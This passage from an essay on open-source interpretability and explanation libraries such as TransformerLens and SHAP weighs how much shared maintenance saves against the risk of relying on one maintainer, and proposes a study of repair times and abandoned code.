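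These examples are good evidence that agents reduce the work of writing adapters and making routine repairs. Neither project reports how many hours the agents saved or how long people spent reviewing their work, so the overall saving is unknown. Agents could also weaken the case for shared libraries, because a researcher could ask an agent to repair a small private script. The researcher would still need to check the result, and shared libraries often include tests for this.

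### Savings and concentrated risk

The funding of TransformerLens gives a rough idea of how much pooling maintenance can save. On Manifund, a funding website, the developers asked for $10,000 to pay their main maintainer, Bryce Meyer, for two months of work on the new wrapping system. One supporter noted that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens. That is less than $20 per repository, which would pay for very little programming if each project had to solve the problem alone. The figure is only illustrative, because some of those repositories were probably inactive and the full system took longer than two months.

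The same case shows how much can depend on one person. Meyer later had to step back, and Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. The handover went well enough for version 3.0 to be released two months later, but Larson had already been contributing for several months and had worked with Meyer before.

SHAP has a broader base of contributors. As of September 2025, the main SHAP repository had 2,230 changes by 254 people, according to ecosyste.ms' *shap-legacy*. The most active contributor made about 38% of the changes (a distribution score of 0.618). Another ecosyste.ms record from that month lists 690 open issues, a count that on GitHub includes proposed changes awaiting a decision.

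A shared library saves the most work when many projects use it and its maintainers avoid changes that break users' code. Suppose 500 projects would each need two hours to adapt to a new version of NumPy. If a library maintainer can make the repair for all of them in 20 hours, the library saves 980 hours. If the maintainer also changes the output format and each project needs an hour to adapt, the saving falls to 480 hours. With only ten projects, the repair would save nothing even if the format stayed the same.

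Some designs make users less dependent on a library's maintainers. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how outside packages can now add their own adapters, so a researcher with an unusual model does not have to wait for the main project to support it. An open licence also lets users fork the library if its maintainers stop working on it or change their terms. Both options work only if someone else is willing to maintain the adapter or fork.

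On balance, the cases suggest that shared libraries reduce the work of maintaining widely used methods. For rarely used methods, a researcher may do just as well with a short script that depends on few other packages.

### Data that would settle it

The cases include a few repair times, such as Alibi's four months for NumPy 1.24 and SHAP's 110 days for Keras 3. It is hard to say whether these are slow, because there are no comparable figures for code that researchers publish with a single method. Researchers might fix their own script in an afternoon or never fix it.

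A fair study would start with a list of changes in NumPy, TensorFlow, Transformers and similar packages that broke explanation code. For each change, it would record how long shared libraries and single-method projects took to release a repair, and how many hours people spent on it. It would also have to include projects that never released a repair, since leaving them out would make repairs look faster on average than they were.

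Researchers could measure abandonment by trying to run the original code for methods published in, for example, 2018, 2021 and 2024 on current software. They would do the same with the shared libraries that offered those methods at the time, including libraries that have since been discontinued. For each program, they would record whether it runs, whether it reproduces the original result and how long a repair takes. They should compare methods of similar popularity, because developers are more likely to add popular methods to a library and maintain them.

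The study would also need to count the work that libraries pass on to their users. SHAP's change of format would be a good test case, because researchers could search public code for scripts that still expect results in the old format and see how many of them crash and how many keep running with the wrong numbers.
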